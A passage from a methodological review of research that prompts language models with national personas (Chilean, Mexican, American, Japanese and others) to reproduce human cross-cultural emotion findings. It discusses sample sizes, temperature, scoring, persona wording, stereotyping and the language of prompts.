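A researcher who followed the rule as described would, on average, stop at a sample size of about 28. The chance of getting past 180 without one clean set is about 1 in 3,000. Yet Gemini's threshold was 190, and so was the average across models and personas. The researchers may have used a different rule, such as looking for the size from which every later set was clean. By chance alone, that rule would give 190 or more, or no threshold at all, about 95% of the time, because the largest size they tried was 200. If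 they had continued to 400 under that rule, the threshold would probably have been near 400.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues adapted the procedure from Dudy and colleagues, who settled on 80 repetitions of their mixed-emotion survey. The earlier rule required a median p-value above 0.5. When two samples come from the same source, p-values are spread about evenly between 0 and 1, so their median is above 0.5 roughly half the time at any sample size.

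It makes more sense to choose the number of repetitions from the precision the test needs. To estimate a model's average to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96σ/0.1)²

answers. This is 16 if the standard deviation is 0.2 and 385 if it is 1. A small pilot for each prompt would show which case applies.

Extra effort is usually better spent on more events. Let the true gap between two personas vary from one event to another with a standard deviation of τ. With k events and n answers per persona for each event, the standard error of the average gap is

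√(τ²/k + 2σ²/(kn)).

If τ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, four events with 190 repetitions each give a standard error of 0.25 points, nearly all of it from the small number of events. Forty events with 19 repetitions each require the same number of answers and reduce the standard error to 0.08. The number of answers matters because collecting them can be slow: one persona's full set of prompts took 10 to 16 hours for GPT and Gemini and 50 hours for DeepSeek.

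### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature can make answers less uniform, but it can also make them unusable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues first tried a temperature of 2, but most models became incoherent. At 1.5, Gemini and DeepSeek still gave usable answers, but the open models broke the required format so often that over 70% of responses were unusable, so the researchers set Phi, Mistral and Qwen to 1. They left GPT at its default.

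For most models, the effective number of scale points hardly changed, as one would expect if a model strongly favors one rating. If one answer has a probability of 99.9% at a temperature of 1 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.1%, raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers the first answer's probability only to 99%.

Qwen was the exception. When answering as a European American, it had used between one and two effective points. The higher temperature added 3.4, bringing the variety of its answers close to the human figure of 4.9. But its total score fell from 4 to 1. It no longer showed a significant lead for anger and frustration over guilt and shame, and its European American persona became the more expressive one. The researchers conclude that models sample too narrowly and also favor the wrong part of the scale.

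GPT's temperature was fixed, yet its score on H4 went from 0 to −1 between runs, and its effective number for Chile rose by a statistically significant 0.135. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the service for its reasoning model accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. If the researchers used that service for R1, as the appendix suggests, the run "at 1.5" was a repeat. DeepSeek's scores on H2b and H3b changed anyway, as did its effective numbers for Mexico and Chile.

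Together, these two models changed on 3 of 16 scores, though their temperature probably stayed the same. The other four changed on 4 of 32. Part of the apparent effect of temperature is therefore ordinary variation between runs, or possibly an unannounced update to the service. A one-point change in the total score is weak evidence that any new setting made a difference. To measure this variation, a researcher should run the original setting at least twice before changing anything.

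Bhattacharyya and colleagues separately tested Mistral at temperatures from 0.2 to 2 and report that most differences were insignificant or tiny, and that higher temperatures mainly made the answers wordier. This is fair for neighboring temperatures but less so for the extremes. Ratings at 0.2 and 2 differed significantly for 94 of 144 prompt–persona combinations, and in 69 of those the rank-biserial correlation was at least 0.13, the researchers' own limit for a negligible effect. The Mann–Whitney test is also poorly suited to this comparison because it can miss a change in spread, which a higher temperature should produce. For example, it finds no difference between a model that always answers 4 and one that answers 3 half the time and 5 the other half.

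### Better ways to score a model

The plus-one, minus-one score also comes from Dudy and colleagues, who applied it to seven comparisons between Japan and the United States. Four of their five models each matched three human results and reversed three others, for a total of 0. GPT-3.5 matched four and reversed two, for a total of 2, which they report as 28.5% on a scale from −100% to 100%.

A score of 0 can therefore come from a mix of successes and reversals, or from a model that shows no differences at all. It is also the average score of a model whose differences point in random directions. With eight predictions, such a model's total would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 and would be 4 or more about 14% of the time. Qwen's printed total of 4, the best in the main experiment, is not strong evidence of cultural knowledge on its own.

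The score gives every prediction the same weight, so a model gains as much for expressing more positive than negative emotions as for reproducing the contrast between closeness and pride. It also ignores the size of the differences, which models often get wrong. Hou and Wang compared GPT-4's effect sizes with people's in two collections of experiments. GPT-4's effect was larger in 68.4% of the comparisons based on scenarios and 52.9% of those from text-based survey experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that some models reproduced the direction of people's results in a study of political headlines, while others exaggerated or distorted their size.

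A more useful report would give the size of each gap in scale points, for both the model and people. The researcher can then divide the model's gap by the human gap. A ratio of 1 means the gaps match, 0 means the model shows no difference, a negative ratio means the model's difference is in the opposite direction, and 3 means its gap is three times as large as the human one. The ratio becomes unstable when the human gap is close to zero, so the researcher should report the two gaps separately in that case.

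Each gap also needs an interval that reflects uncertainty from the choice of events as well as from variation in the model's answers. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data and records how much the result changes. Resampling only the model's answers would give a very narrow interval, because the four events stay fixed. Resampling the events as well shows how much the result depends on them. With only four events, the interval will be wide and rather rough, which is another reason to test more events.

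*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how simple baselines can help interpret a model's score. The study used unpublished data from a 2010 experiment in which Koreans decided whether to buy instant noodles, which brand and how many packs, under 12 different promotions. One baseline ignored the promotion and always predicted the overall distribution of human answers. For the number of packs, this baseline had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.64 from people's answers. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was farther away, at 1.47, even though its averages rose and fell across promotions much as people's did (a correlation of 0.77). For the choice of brand, several models beat the baseline.

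The equivalent baseline for Salvador's questionnaire would be the combined ratings of all three nationalities. If a model's ratings under a Chilean persona are further from the Chileans' ratings than this baseline is, the persona has not helped.

The best score a model can reasonably reach depends on how well people match other people. Hou and Wang describe a study of 1,052 American adults in which people who answered the same survey twice gave matching answers 79.5% of the time. A model given each person's interview and earlier survey answers predicted 72.8% of answers correctly, about 92% of the human rate. Given only demographic details, it predicted 60.4%, or 76% of the human rate.

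For group comparisons, the equivalent is a second sample of people. Two random samples of 200 from a population that used all six ratings equally would differ by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.17 on average. Salvador's eight results also would not all reappear in every new sample. If each had an 80% chance of reaching significance again, and those that failed to were counted as no difference, a new group of people would score 6.4 out of 8 on average.

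These reference points can be combined with the model's result in a single score. If B is the baseline's distance from people, C the distance between two human samples, and W the model's distance, then

score = (B − W)/(B − C).

A score of 0 means the model is only as close to people as the baseline is, and 1 means it is as close as another human sample would be. With B at 0.37, C at 0.17 and W at 0.27, the model scores 0.5. If W rose to 0.57, the score would be −1. The formula works only if B is clearly larger than C. If nationality makes little difference to people's ratings, the combined distribution may be as close to the Chileans as a second Chilean sample, so the test cannot show whether the model has captured anything specific to Chile.

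## Assigning the model a cultural persona

A persona can bring a model's ratings closer to Chileans' ratings only if the model responds differently to "Chilean" and "American," and in roughly the right way. The wording of the personas may partly explain why the six-model test found mostly the wrong differences.

### What the persona line specifies

Bhattacharyya and colleagues took their persona lines from the criteria that Salvador's team had used to recruit participants. The Mexican persona is "a Mexican person" who is a citizen of Mexico, was born there and lives there. The Chilean line differs only in the country. The American persona is "a white American person" with matching citizenship, birthplace and residence, and its description adds the sentence "You are ethnically European American or Caucasian."

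The American line therefore mentions ethnicity twice, and the other two never do. This is faithful to the human study, which screened only the Americans for ethnicity. But Salvador's team used the criterion to select people, while the model receives it as part of the text it continues. If y is the average rating, the gap between the two personas combines an effect of nationality with an effect of the ethnic label:

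y(white American) − y(Chilean) = [y(American) − y(Chilean)] + [y(white American) − y(American)].

Suppose a model rates closeness at 4.5 for an American of unstated ethnicity, 4.9 for a white American and 4.7 for a Chilean. The test, which compares the white American with the Chilean, would show the American persona ahead by 0.2 points, although nationality alone puts the Chilean ahead by 0.2. Specifying ethnicity could therefore have affected one of the test's most surprising results, that five of the six models gave their American persona the higher ratings for engaging emotions. Adding an American persona with no stated ethnicity would show whether it did. The English version of the Mexican and Chilean prompts can't show this because it also left out ethnicity.

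The personas have no stated age, although the Americans in the human study averaged 37 and the Chileans 24. Two of the four events involve an exam or assignment, so a model may well treat all three personas as students. A researcher could run the test once with ages drawn from each human sample and once with the same age for every persona. Comparing the results would show how much age affects the model's answers, even if it had no systematic effect on people's.

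The English lines don't specify the persona's sex, but the Spanish ones use *ciudadano*, the masculine form of "citizen." The masculine can refer to anyone in Spanish, but it usually suggests a man when it describes one particular person. If a model associates certain emotions with men, the masculine wording would affect only the Latin American personas. Alternating *ciudadano* with *ciudadana* would avoid the problem.

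All 190 repetitions also used the same line, and so described the same person, whereas Salvador's participants differed in age, sex, income and much else. This may explain some of the narrowness of the models' answers. Taking the details for each repetition from a real participant would make the comparison fairer.

### Answering as a person or about a person

A few words in a prompt can determine whether a model simulates a Chilean ("You are a Chilean person") or describes one ("How would a person from Chile feel?"). This change of perspective can alter the answers even when the prompt mentions no nationality. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), in its 2026 revision, describes an experiment on appraisals, the judgments people make about a situation, such as how pleasant it is, how much effort it requires and who is responsible for it. Eight models rated everyday situations on 17 such judgments,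 covering 15 emotions.

The researchers then replaced "Imagine you are a person who" with "Consider a person who." Four models showed no significant change in any of the 255 combinations of emotion and judgment. Gemini 3.7 Flash changed on one, DeepSeek R1 and Phi-4 on 10 each, and Muse Glimmer 30B on 38. In all 21 significant changes in effort and exertion, the models rated unpleasant situations as less demanding for someone else than for "you." If a researcher used one perspective for Americans and the other for Chileans, this shift could be mistaken for a cultural difference.

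In the Spanish prompts, "Es una persona chilena" can mean either "you are a Chilean person" or "he or she is a Chilean person," because Spanish often omits the pronoun and the formal "you" shares its verb form with "he" and "she." The preceding line favors the first reading because it asks the model to answer as the person described. Adding the pronoun *usted* would remove the ambiguity, which the English prompt doesn't have.

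### Telling the model to consider its culture

A prompt can also instruct the model to take the persona's culture into account. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) tested this with symptoms of depression. Clinical studies have found that Western patients tend to emphasize emotional symptoms such as sadness, while many East Asian patients report more bodily ones, such as fatigue or pain. In one study cited in the paper, 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians.

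The personas were people with depression who were American, Canadian, Australian, Japanese, Chinese or Indian. Each had to select one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14, five of which were bodily. The plain prompt asked which symptoms the persona was experiencing. The other version also told the persona to pay close attention to "your cultural background" and consider which symptoms people of that background were likely to express. That addition changes the question as well as the emphasis, since what a Japanese patient feels may differ from what Japanese patients usually tell others.

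The researchers tested GPT-4o and small versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, repeating each prompt 100 times. They compared Eastern with Western personas in English across 30 settings, which combined five models, three numbers of symptoms and two prompts. Only three settings matched the clinical pattern, and in all three the model had to choose a single symptom. The table gives the share of bodily symptoms among those choices.

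| Model | Western, plain prompt | Eastern, plain prompt | Western, told to consider culture | Eastern, told to consider culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 65% | 54% | 49% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 64% | 38% | 73% |
| Qwen | 58% | 62% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 5% | 3% |

The persona instruction produced a large difference in the expected direction for GPT-4o and a smaller one for Llama. Qwen slightly matched the expected pattern without the instruction, but the instruction reversed this. The published figures, rounded to the nearest percentage point, show no difference between personas in 12 of the 30 settings. In 15 others, the Western personas chose bodily symptoms more often, usually by five points or less.

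Asking the models to choose several symptoms could hardly have shown a difference between nationalities. If a model always picks fatigue, low mood and loss of interest, one third of its choices will be bodily whatever the nationality. When Gemma and Qwen chose three symptoms, 33% of their choices were bodily for both groups under both prompts. A single choice is more sensitive and closer to the main complaint that brings a patient to a clinic.

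To compare the full pattern of choices, Sakai and colleagues used cosine similarity. If p(i) and q(i) are the shares of symptom i in the two groups' choices, it is

Σ p(i)q(i) / √(Σ p(i)² · Σ q(i)²).

The result is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the groups have no chosen symptom in common. In English it ranged from 0.77 to 1.00, and it was at least 0.95 whenever the model chose three or five symptoms.

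Such values can make two groups look more alike than they are. If one group chooses fatigue 55% of the time and low mood 45%, and the other does the reverse, the similarity is 0.98 despite the ten-point gap. But a gap as large as 60% against 13% would lower it to about 0.67 in this two-symptom example, below any value the researchers found in English.

The models chose the same few symptoms most often in every setting. On a scale where 100% means a symptom was chosen every time, fatigue averaged 62%, low mood 59% and loss of interest 39%. Suicidal thoughts were at 0%, perhaps because of safety training, although one of the clinical studies found them more common among Chinese patients than among Australians. Llama showed one consistent difference, selecting "worthlessness and guilt" more often for Eastern personas in all six of its English settings. This matches the common association of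 East Asia with guilt and shame rather than the clinical pattern.

### Adding a control with no nationality

Comparing two personas can show that they differ, but not which of them departs from the model's usual answer. To find that out, a researcher needs the same prompt without a nationality. Sakai and colleagues included one that described only a "person with depression." The model's answers to this prompt closely resembled those of both the Western and the Eastern personas in most settings and did not consistently lean toward either, so there was little sign of an American default in this task.

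The control also showed that mentioning a nationality changed Gemma's answers much more than the choice of nationality did, an effect that comparing only the personas would have missed. When Gemma was told to consider culture and had to choose one symptom, its answers with a nationality had nothing in common with its answers without one, but the Western and Eastern personas' answers were still similar to each other, at 0.89.

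The researchers also wrote the Eastern personas' prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi, while the Western ones stayed in English. The match with the clinical pattern improved in 15 of the 30 settings. The average change was tiny and not significant, but there were large changes in opposite directions. DeepSeek's match improved in all six of its settings, whereas Llama, GPT-4o and Qwen moved away from the clinical pattern when choosing a single symptom. According to the published figures, the number of settings in which Eastern personas chose more bodily symptoms rose from 3 to 15.

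### Separating the persona from the event

Nationality has clearer effects when a model has to name an emotion. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) gave four models 110 nationality personas and 7,665 descriptions of emotional events. The descriptions came from ISEAR, an international survey in which students described times they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, guilt or shame. Given "After a big fight with my parents," Gemma answered "anger" with an American persona and "sadness" with a Zambian one.

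Shame was more common in the models' answers for Asian and Pacific countries; fear, joy and disappointment were more common for African countries; and embarrassment and regret were more common for Western Europe and similar countries. Most of these regional differences were statistically significant, but each region had more than 168,000 answers per model and prompt wording, so even very small differences would be significant.

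One of the three wordings may have encouraged stereotypes by telling the model to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity," which implies that people of the same nationality share a nature. Llama also refused to answer more often for Asian and Pacific personas (6.0%) than for those from other regions (3.3% to 3.8%). When assigned a North Korean persona, it refused to name the emotion felt when a father came home after a long illness. Researchers should report refusals by nationality, since the remaining answers may otherwise be misleading.

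For 16 countries, the researchers could compare the models' answers with the emotions the students had reported. Agreement was high for joy (85% to 98%) and sadness (75% to 95%), but for shame it ranged from 20% in Australia and the United States to 65% in Malawi. Each country's score depends on both the persona and the stories its students told, so agreement on shame may have been higher for Malawi because its students described more recognizable events, rather than because the models understand Malawian shame better than American shame.

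Kamruzzaman and colleagues also added the person's sex to the persona. Models answered with anger and shame more often for men, and with sadness and fear more often for women. The accuracy figures for this part need checking, because separate measurements would almost never agree so closely. Compared with the personas that gave only a country, accuracy for fear rose by exactly 0.05 for women and fell by exactly 0.01 for men in all 16 countries.

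*Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, by Aizirek Turdubaeva and Uichin Lee, separates two influences on a country's score, the country the events come from and the nationality of the persona. Turdubaeva and Lee took 350 ISEAR events from each of 15 countries and gave each event to 15 nationality personas. A Chinese student's story went to a Chinese persona, a Brazilian persona and so on. With six models, this produced 472,500 answers.

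GPT-4o's average accuracy varied less by persona (72% to 75%) than by the country where the events came from (62% to 80%). Giving the model a persona from the writer's own country made almost no difference overall. In the published figures for GPT-4o, accuracy averages 74% whether or not the two countries match. The clearest exception was China, where the Chinese persona was correct on 67% of the Chinese events, compared with 62% for the other personas, a difference of about 18 events out of 350.

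Events from China were hard for the models under every persona, but the experiment doesn't show why. Translation may have contributed, since most students wrote in their own language and the models read English versions. Chinese students may also have given less detail, or described situations that are less common in English text.

"Right" means that the model named the emotion the writer had reported. Turdubaeva and Lee's study has no data on how Chinese readers would interpret a Brazilian student's story. If Chinese and Brazilian people interpret some events differently, a perfectly simulated Chinese reader would sometimes disagree with the writer and be marked wrong. The small differences between personas therefore show that the persona's nationality had little effect on accuracy, but not that the models interpret events as people from those countries would. Testing that would require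 human readers from each country to label the same stories.

### Why a label can change when finer judgments do not

The appraisal experiment in *Too Categorical to be Human* also tested personas of different nationalities. The researchers gave each model 270 situations and asked it to rate each one from 1 to 11 on the 17 judgments. They repeated all 4,590 questions with personas from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark and Japan, chosen to be culturally far apart. For all eight models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the ratings with each persona were statistically indistinguishable from those with no persona.

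The test could detect an effect. When the researchers described a personality instead of a nationality, such as a highly neurotic or disagreeable person, the pattern of judgments changed for most emotions, between 59% of them for GPT-5.6 Luna and 91% for DeepSeek R1, averaged over ten personalities. However, each emotion had only about 18 situations. With two groups of that size, a difference must be close to one standard deviation for even a simple comparison of averages to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test could therefore have missed smaller effects of nationality on particular emotions.

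It's also unclear how much the ratings should have changed. All 72 human participants lived in the United States, so there were no Japanese or Nigerian ratings to compare with, and the researchers had removed cultural references from the situations. The result shows that the personas had little effect, but not how far they fell short of real cultural differences.

This seems to conflict with the effect of nationality on emotion labels, but there are two reasons why both results can be true. The first is that the appraisal prompts named the emotion. They described a situation and added, for example, "and you felt anger." Suppose a persona affects which emotion a model chooses, but every persona judges anger in the same way. The average judgment is then

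Σ P(e | persona) · A(e),

where P(e | persona) is the probability of choosing emotion e and A(e) is the usual judgment for that emotion. Say that after a fight with their parents, an American persona feels anger 70% of the time and sadness 30%, and a Zambian persona the reverse. If the models rate other people's responsibility at 9 for anger and 5 for sadness, the averages will be 7.8 and 6.2. Once the prompt says that both felt anger, both averages will be 9, and the difference disappears.

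The second reason is that a single label can exaggerate a small change. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives the answer with the highest score. If "anger" scores 2.0 and "sadness" scores 1.9, the model answers "anger" every time. A persona that raises the score for "sadness" by 0.2 makes it answer "sadness" every time. At a temperature of 1, the same change would only lower the probability of "anger," compared with "sadness," from about 52% to 48%. Turdubaeva and Lee used a temperature of 0, so a slight change in scores could have changed their models' answers.

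If a model names a different emotion when it is given a cultural persona, that is weak evidence that it represents the culture in any depth. To reproduce Salvador's finding, the model would have to change the balance between closeness and pride, and change it by different amounts after a success and after bad news. Having the model rate several emotions for the same event, with and without an assigned nationality, is a better test than having the persona name a single emotion.

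### Stereotypes and flattened groups

Even when a persona changes a model's answers, the new answers may reflect what outsiders say about a group. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson make this objection in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025). People rarely state their identity when they write online, so a phrase such as "a Chilean person" may appear more often in text about Chileans than in text by them. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely words, which favors a group's typical answer over the range of answers its members would give.

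One study compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities and found that the models both misrepresented groups and made them too uniform. It also argues that prompting a model with an identity can imply that gender or race determines what a person thinks. The study covered demographic groups within a population, so its results may not carry over unchanged to nationalities.

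Explanations collected by Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that something similar can happen with nationality. They asked Llama how it would feel about a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house. As a Chinese persona, it chose shame and cited Confucian values. As an Indian persona, it chose frustration and explained that such arguments are common in India because of cultural and family expectations. As an American persona, it chose anxiety and expressed worry about the relationship, without mentioning American culture. Sakai and colleagues raise a related concern that their English prompts may have drawn on Western descriptions of Eastern patients.

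A model can both stereotype and flatten cultural groups even if it gets the average difference between them right. Suppose Chileans rate closeness half a point higher than Americans on average, and ratings within each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. A randomly chosen Chilean will then give a higher rating than a randomly chosen American about 59% of the time. If a model reproduces the half-point gap but its ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.2, its simulated Chilean will give the higher rating about 96% of the time. The model would then portray Chileans as almost always warmer than Americans, a stereotype that the human data contradict.

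A researcher can test whether a model's Chilean persona reflects outsiders' views by asking Chileans to answer the questionnaire for themselves and Americans to guess how Chileans would answer. If the persona's answers are closer to the Americans' guesses than to the Chileans' own answers, the persona reflects outsiders' views. The test works only where the guesses are wrong, because accurate guesses would match the Chileans' answers.

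Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest several remedies that reduced but did not eliminate the problems in their tests. One is to replace an identity label, such as "a Chilean person," with a name common in the group, but names also carry information about sex, age and class. A name may not identify a country either, since a Valentina Rojas could live in Santiago or Guadalajara. Another remedy, for researchers who mainly want varied answers, is to describe something other than demographic identity, such as personality.

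The appraisal experiment shows the limits of that approach. Giving the models personality descriptions made their judgments less uniform, but in 81% of the combinations of model and personality, it also moved those judgments further from people's. Researchers should compare the spread of answers with people's and also ask people from each country whether the persona's explanations sound like their own.

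## Choosing the language of the questions

Psychologists usually question people in their own language. Salvador's Latin American participants answered in Spanish and the Americans in English, and Miyamoto's respondents answered in Japanese or English. A researcher who copies this procedure would question the model in Spanish when it has a Chilean persona and in English when it has an American one. If the ratings differ, the cause could be the persona, the language of the questions, or both.

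### Separating persona and language

A study can separate the effects of persona and language by giving each persona the questions in both languages, just as it can separate the effects of persona and situation by giving every persona the situations from every culture. These invented ratings of overall expressiveness show what can go wrong when a study includes only two of the four combinations of persona and language.

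| Invented average rating | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| American persona | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Chilean persona | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The Chilean persona is 0.2 points more expressive than the American persona in both languages, which agrees with the human data. But this model gives lower ratings in Spanish, so comparing the Chilean persona in Spanish (3.3) with the American persona in English (3.4) makes the American persona look more expressive.

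The human studies have the same weakness, since part of the difference between Chileans and Americans could come from the questionnaire's language. Psychologists could test this by recruiting Chileans fluent in Spanish and English and randomly assigning each person to one version. The results might not apply to other Chileans, because bilingual people may be better educated or have lived abroad.

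It would also help to know whether the language had changed how the bilinguals were thinking. *Limits of a Second Language*, a study of communication in management teams, uses a word-grouping task as an indicator. Given "dog," "rabbit" and "carrot," Westerners are more likely to group by category and pair the dog with the rabbit, while Chinese people are more likely to group by relationship and pair the rabbit with the carrot.

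A researcher testing a model can easily fill all four cells of the table, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues left one empty, as did Sakai and colleagues. Dudy and colleagues filled all four. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) also did so in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, where they questioned 20 models about moral values.

| Study | American or Western persona, English | American or Western persona, other language | Other persona, English | Other persona, own language |
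|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues (Spanish) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sakai and colleagues (Japanese, Chinese, Hindi) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dudy and colleagues (Japanese) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Haslett and colleagues (Chinese) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers can also vary the language of one part of the prompt at a time. In *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), one set of prompts combined an English persona line with Arabic survey questions, and another did the reverse. Comparing these with prompts in a single language can show whether differences in the model's answers come from the language of the persona line or of the questions.

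### Mixed emotions in English and Japanese

Dudy and colleagues first varied only the language of the questions. They gave their version of Miyamoto's survey to Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, all since replaced by newer models. Each model answered 80 times in English and 80 times in Japanese, with no nationality in the prompt. The researchers then checked whether the English and Japanese answers differed in the same way as those of Miyamoto's American and Japanese respondents.

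| Event | What respondents rated | Higher among people | Models that matched | Models that reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Wish to influence or change the situation | Japanese | 4 | 1 |
| Success | Feeling responsible for other people's feelings | Japanese | 3 | 2 |
| Success | Happiness together with fear of troubling others | Japanese | 4 | 1 |
| Success | Positive together with negative emotion | Japanese | 0 | 1 |
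| Failure | Wish to influence or change the situation | Americans | 1 | 3 |
| Failure | Feeling responsible for other people's feelings | Japanese | 2 | 3 |
| Failure | Holding others responsible for one's own feelings | Americans | 2 | 3 |

GPT-3.5's total of 2 and the other models' totals of 0 come from these results. Only two of the seven predictions concern mixed emotions. Every model except GPT-4 reproduced the more specific one, happiness combined with a fear of troubling others. None reproduced the general one, but the human evidence for it was weak (p < 0.1). The other five predictions concern responsibility and the wish to change things, so a total of 0 is weak evidence about whether a model can portray mixed emotions.

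A simple bias can also raise the total. Japanese respondents gave the higher ratings in five of the seven comparisons, so a model that always gave higher ratings in Japanese would match five and reverse two. Its total would be 3, which is higher than that of any real model.

Ratings of how much one would want to change the situation show signs of such a bias. Among people, the Japanese gave higher ratings than the Americans after a success and lower ratings after a failure. In most models, the Japanese answers were higher in both cases. Dudy and colleagues could not tell whether the models were insensitive to the type of event or had all made the same isolated mistake.

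In a second experiment, they added the sentence "Please rate it as a Japanese participant," or the same with "American," to both versions of the survey. They compared the four sets of answers on the same seven measures and called two sets similar on a measure if a t-test found no significant difference. Across the five models, 70 comparisons changed only the nationality and 70 changed only the language. According to their published counts, changing the nationality made a significant difference in 31 of the 70 comparisons, and changing the language did in 65. All five cases in which the language made no significant difference came from Mistral.

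Language had the stronger influence on these models, but it may not have made their answers more Japanese. Dudy and colleagues did not report whether the differences in this experiment were in the same direction as Miyamoto's. A poor translation could also produce significant differences on nearly every measure.

Surprisingly, models answering in Japanese gave different ratings when the added sentence told them to answer as a Japanese participant. The ratings differed on all seven measures in all five models, and the same was true in English. Perhaps any instruction to answer as a participant changes the ratings. Adding "Please rate it as a participant," without a nationality, would have tested this.

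The third experiment covered eight languages, and the prompts again specified no nationality. Dudy and colleagues expected answers to be similar among Japanese, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese, and among English, French, German and Spanish. Each group has six possible language pairs, which gives 30 comparisons per group across the five models. They found similar answers in 10 of the East Asian comparisons and five of the European ones, and none of those five involved English.

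They suggest that the models may have picked up on a shared East Asian culture, or that they had too little text in these languages to tell the cultures apart. Human answers could distinguish between these explanations, but Miyamoto surveyed only Japanese and American respondents. If Korean and Vietnamese people answer the survey differently, a model that gives the same answers in both languages is wrong.

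### English prompts for Mexican and Chilean personas

In their main experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues questioned the Mexican and Chilean personas in Spanish, following the human study. When they repeated the experiment in English, agreement with people improved in all six models. The total score rose by four points for Gemini, three for GPT and Phi, two for DeepSeek and one for Mistral and Qwen.

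All the changes were in H2b, H3b and H4, the predictions that compare the size of an effect between the two groups. A model whose answers don't change with the persona scores 0 out of 3 in total on these predictions.

| Model | H2b, H3b and H4 combined, Spanish prompts | The same, English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini | −1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | −1 | 1 |
| Phi | −3 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 1 |
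| Qwen | 0 | 1 |

GPT and Gemini reproduced all three differences between Latin Americans and European Americans once every prompt was in English. They still did not reproduce the pattern predicted by H1b, that European Americans express disengaging emotions more than engaging ones. Switching to English could not have corrected this, because the American persona had been answering in English from the start.

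Some of the improvement may be ordinary variation between runs. Switching to English changed 12 of the 48 scores, while repeating the experiment with two models, probably at the same temperature, changed 3 of 16. But 10 of the 12 changes were improvements, which would be unlikely if the changes were random. The one-point gains for Mistral and Qwen are weak evidence on their own.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the models contain better information about Latin American culture in English than in Spanish. They suggest that English training text may contain more indirect information about Latin America, and that the result may also reflect the large number of bilingual Latin Americans. This is plausible because models learn from far more English text, but there are several other explanations.

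The simplest explanation is that the models give lower ratings in Spanish. In the invented example, the Spanish prompts made the Latin American personas seem less expressive, and the English prompts removed the problem without drawing on any better knowledge. This could explain the gains on H4, which compares overall expressiveness. It can't fully explain the gains on H2b, which compares gaps between ratings, because lowering every rating equally leaves those gaps unchanged. To explain the H2b gains, Spanish would have to compress the ratings or affect some emotion words more than others.

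Testing the missing condition, an American persona answering in Spanish, would help show why the ratings fell. If this persona's ratings fell as much as the Chilean persona's did, the language would be responsible. If only the Mexican and Chilean personas' ratings fell, that would be much stronger evidence that Spanish prompts draw on poorer information about Latin Americans.

The English prompts may also have drawn more on outsiders' descriptions, which may portray Chileans as warm and expressive. That would raise scores on H4 and H2b, which fit that image, more than on H3b, the less familiar finding that European Americans lean further toward anger and frustration over guilt and shame. The scores fit this pattern. Across the six models, H2b gained eight points and H4 gained five, while H3b improved in two models and worsened in two, for a net gain of one. But an accurate source that covered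 warmth more than anger would produce the same pattern.

Another possible explanation is that models follow instructions better in English and so follow the persona more closely. If so, the weakest models should arguably gain the most from English, because they have the most trouble with other languages. But Mistral 7B, one of the smallest and oldest of the six, gained only one point, while Gemini gained four.

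The prompts differ in more than language. The Spanish version mentions that the questions are part of a study, which the English one doesn't. It tells the model to imagine being "a human," where the English has "like a human." It also switches between the informal and formal words for "you," and labels the rating *valuación*, a word more often used for appraising property. Any of these differences could affect the answers. A researcher could have two or three people translate the prompt independently and run every version. If the answers differ as much between translations as they do between Spanish and English, the language is not the main cause of the difference.

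A better score in English is of limited use to someone in Santiago who writes to a chatbot in Spanish. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that a Spanish-language service may portray Latin Americans' emotional expression less accurately than an English one. Havaldar's volunteers also preferred the answers to English questions when the subject was life in China and Japan.

A persona in English cannot replace a conversation in another language either, according to *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026). Won and Hu gave eight models 600 requests for advice about work, friends, relationships and family, in two ways. In the first, the model received and answered the question in one of 12 languages, such as Korean, and the researchers translated the answer into English. In the second, the model received and answered the question in English, in the persona of a native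 speaker of Korean, for example.

The English personas used more words associated with friendliness and support, but their advice was less concrete and paid less attention to the other person's feelings. They also favored confrontation more often when they had to choose a course of action. For example, one user asked for help with a boyfriend who answered every complaint with "I didn't mean to." GPT-5.5's Korean reply included the hope that he would not hear the feedback as an attack. When it replied in English as a native Korean speaker, it told him to take responsibility.

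Won and Hu did not ask Koreans for advice, so the results don't show which version is closer to what Koreans would say. The two conditions differ in persona as well as language, because the Korean prompts did not tell the model to answer as a Korean. In a test of emotional expression, counting warm words can give a different answer from judging how considerate a message is.

### When language is the only cue to culture

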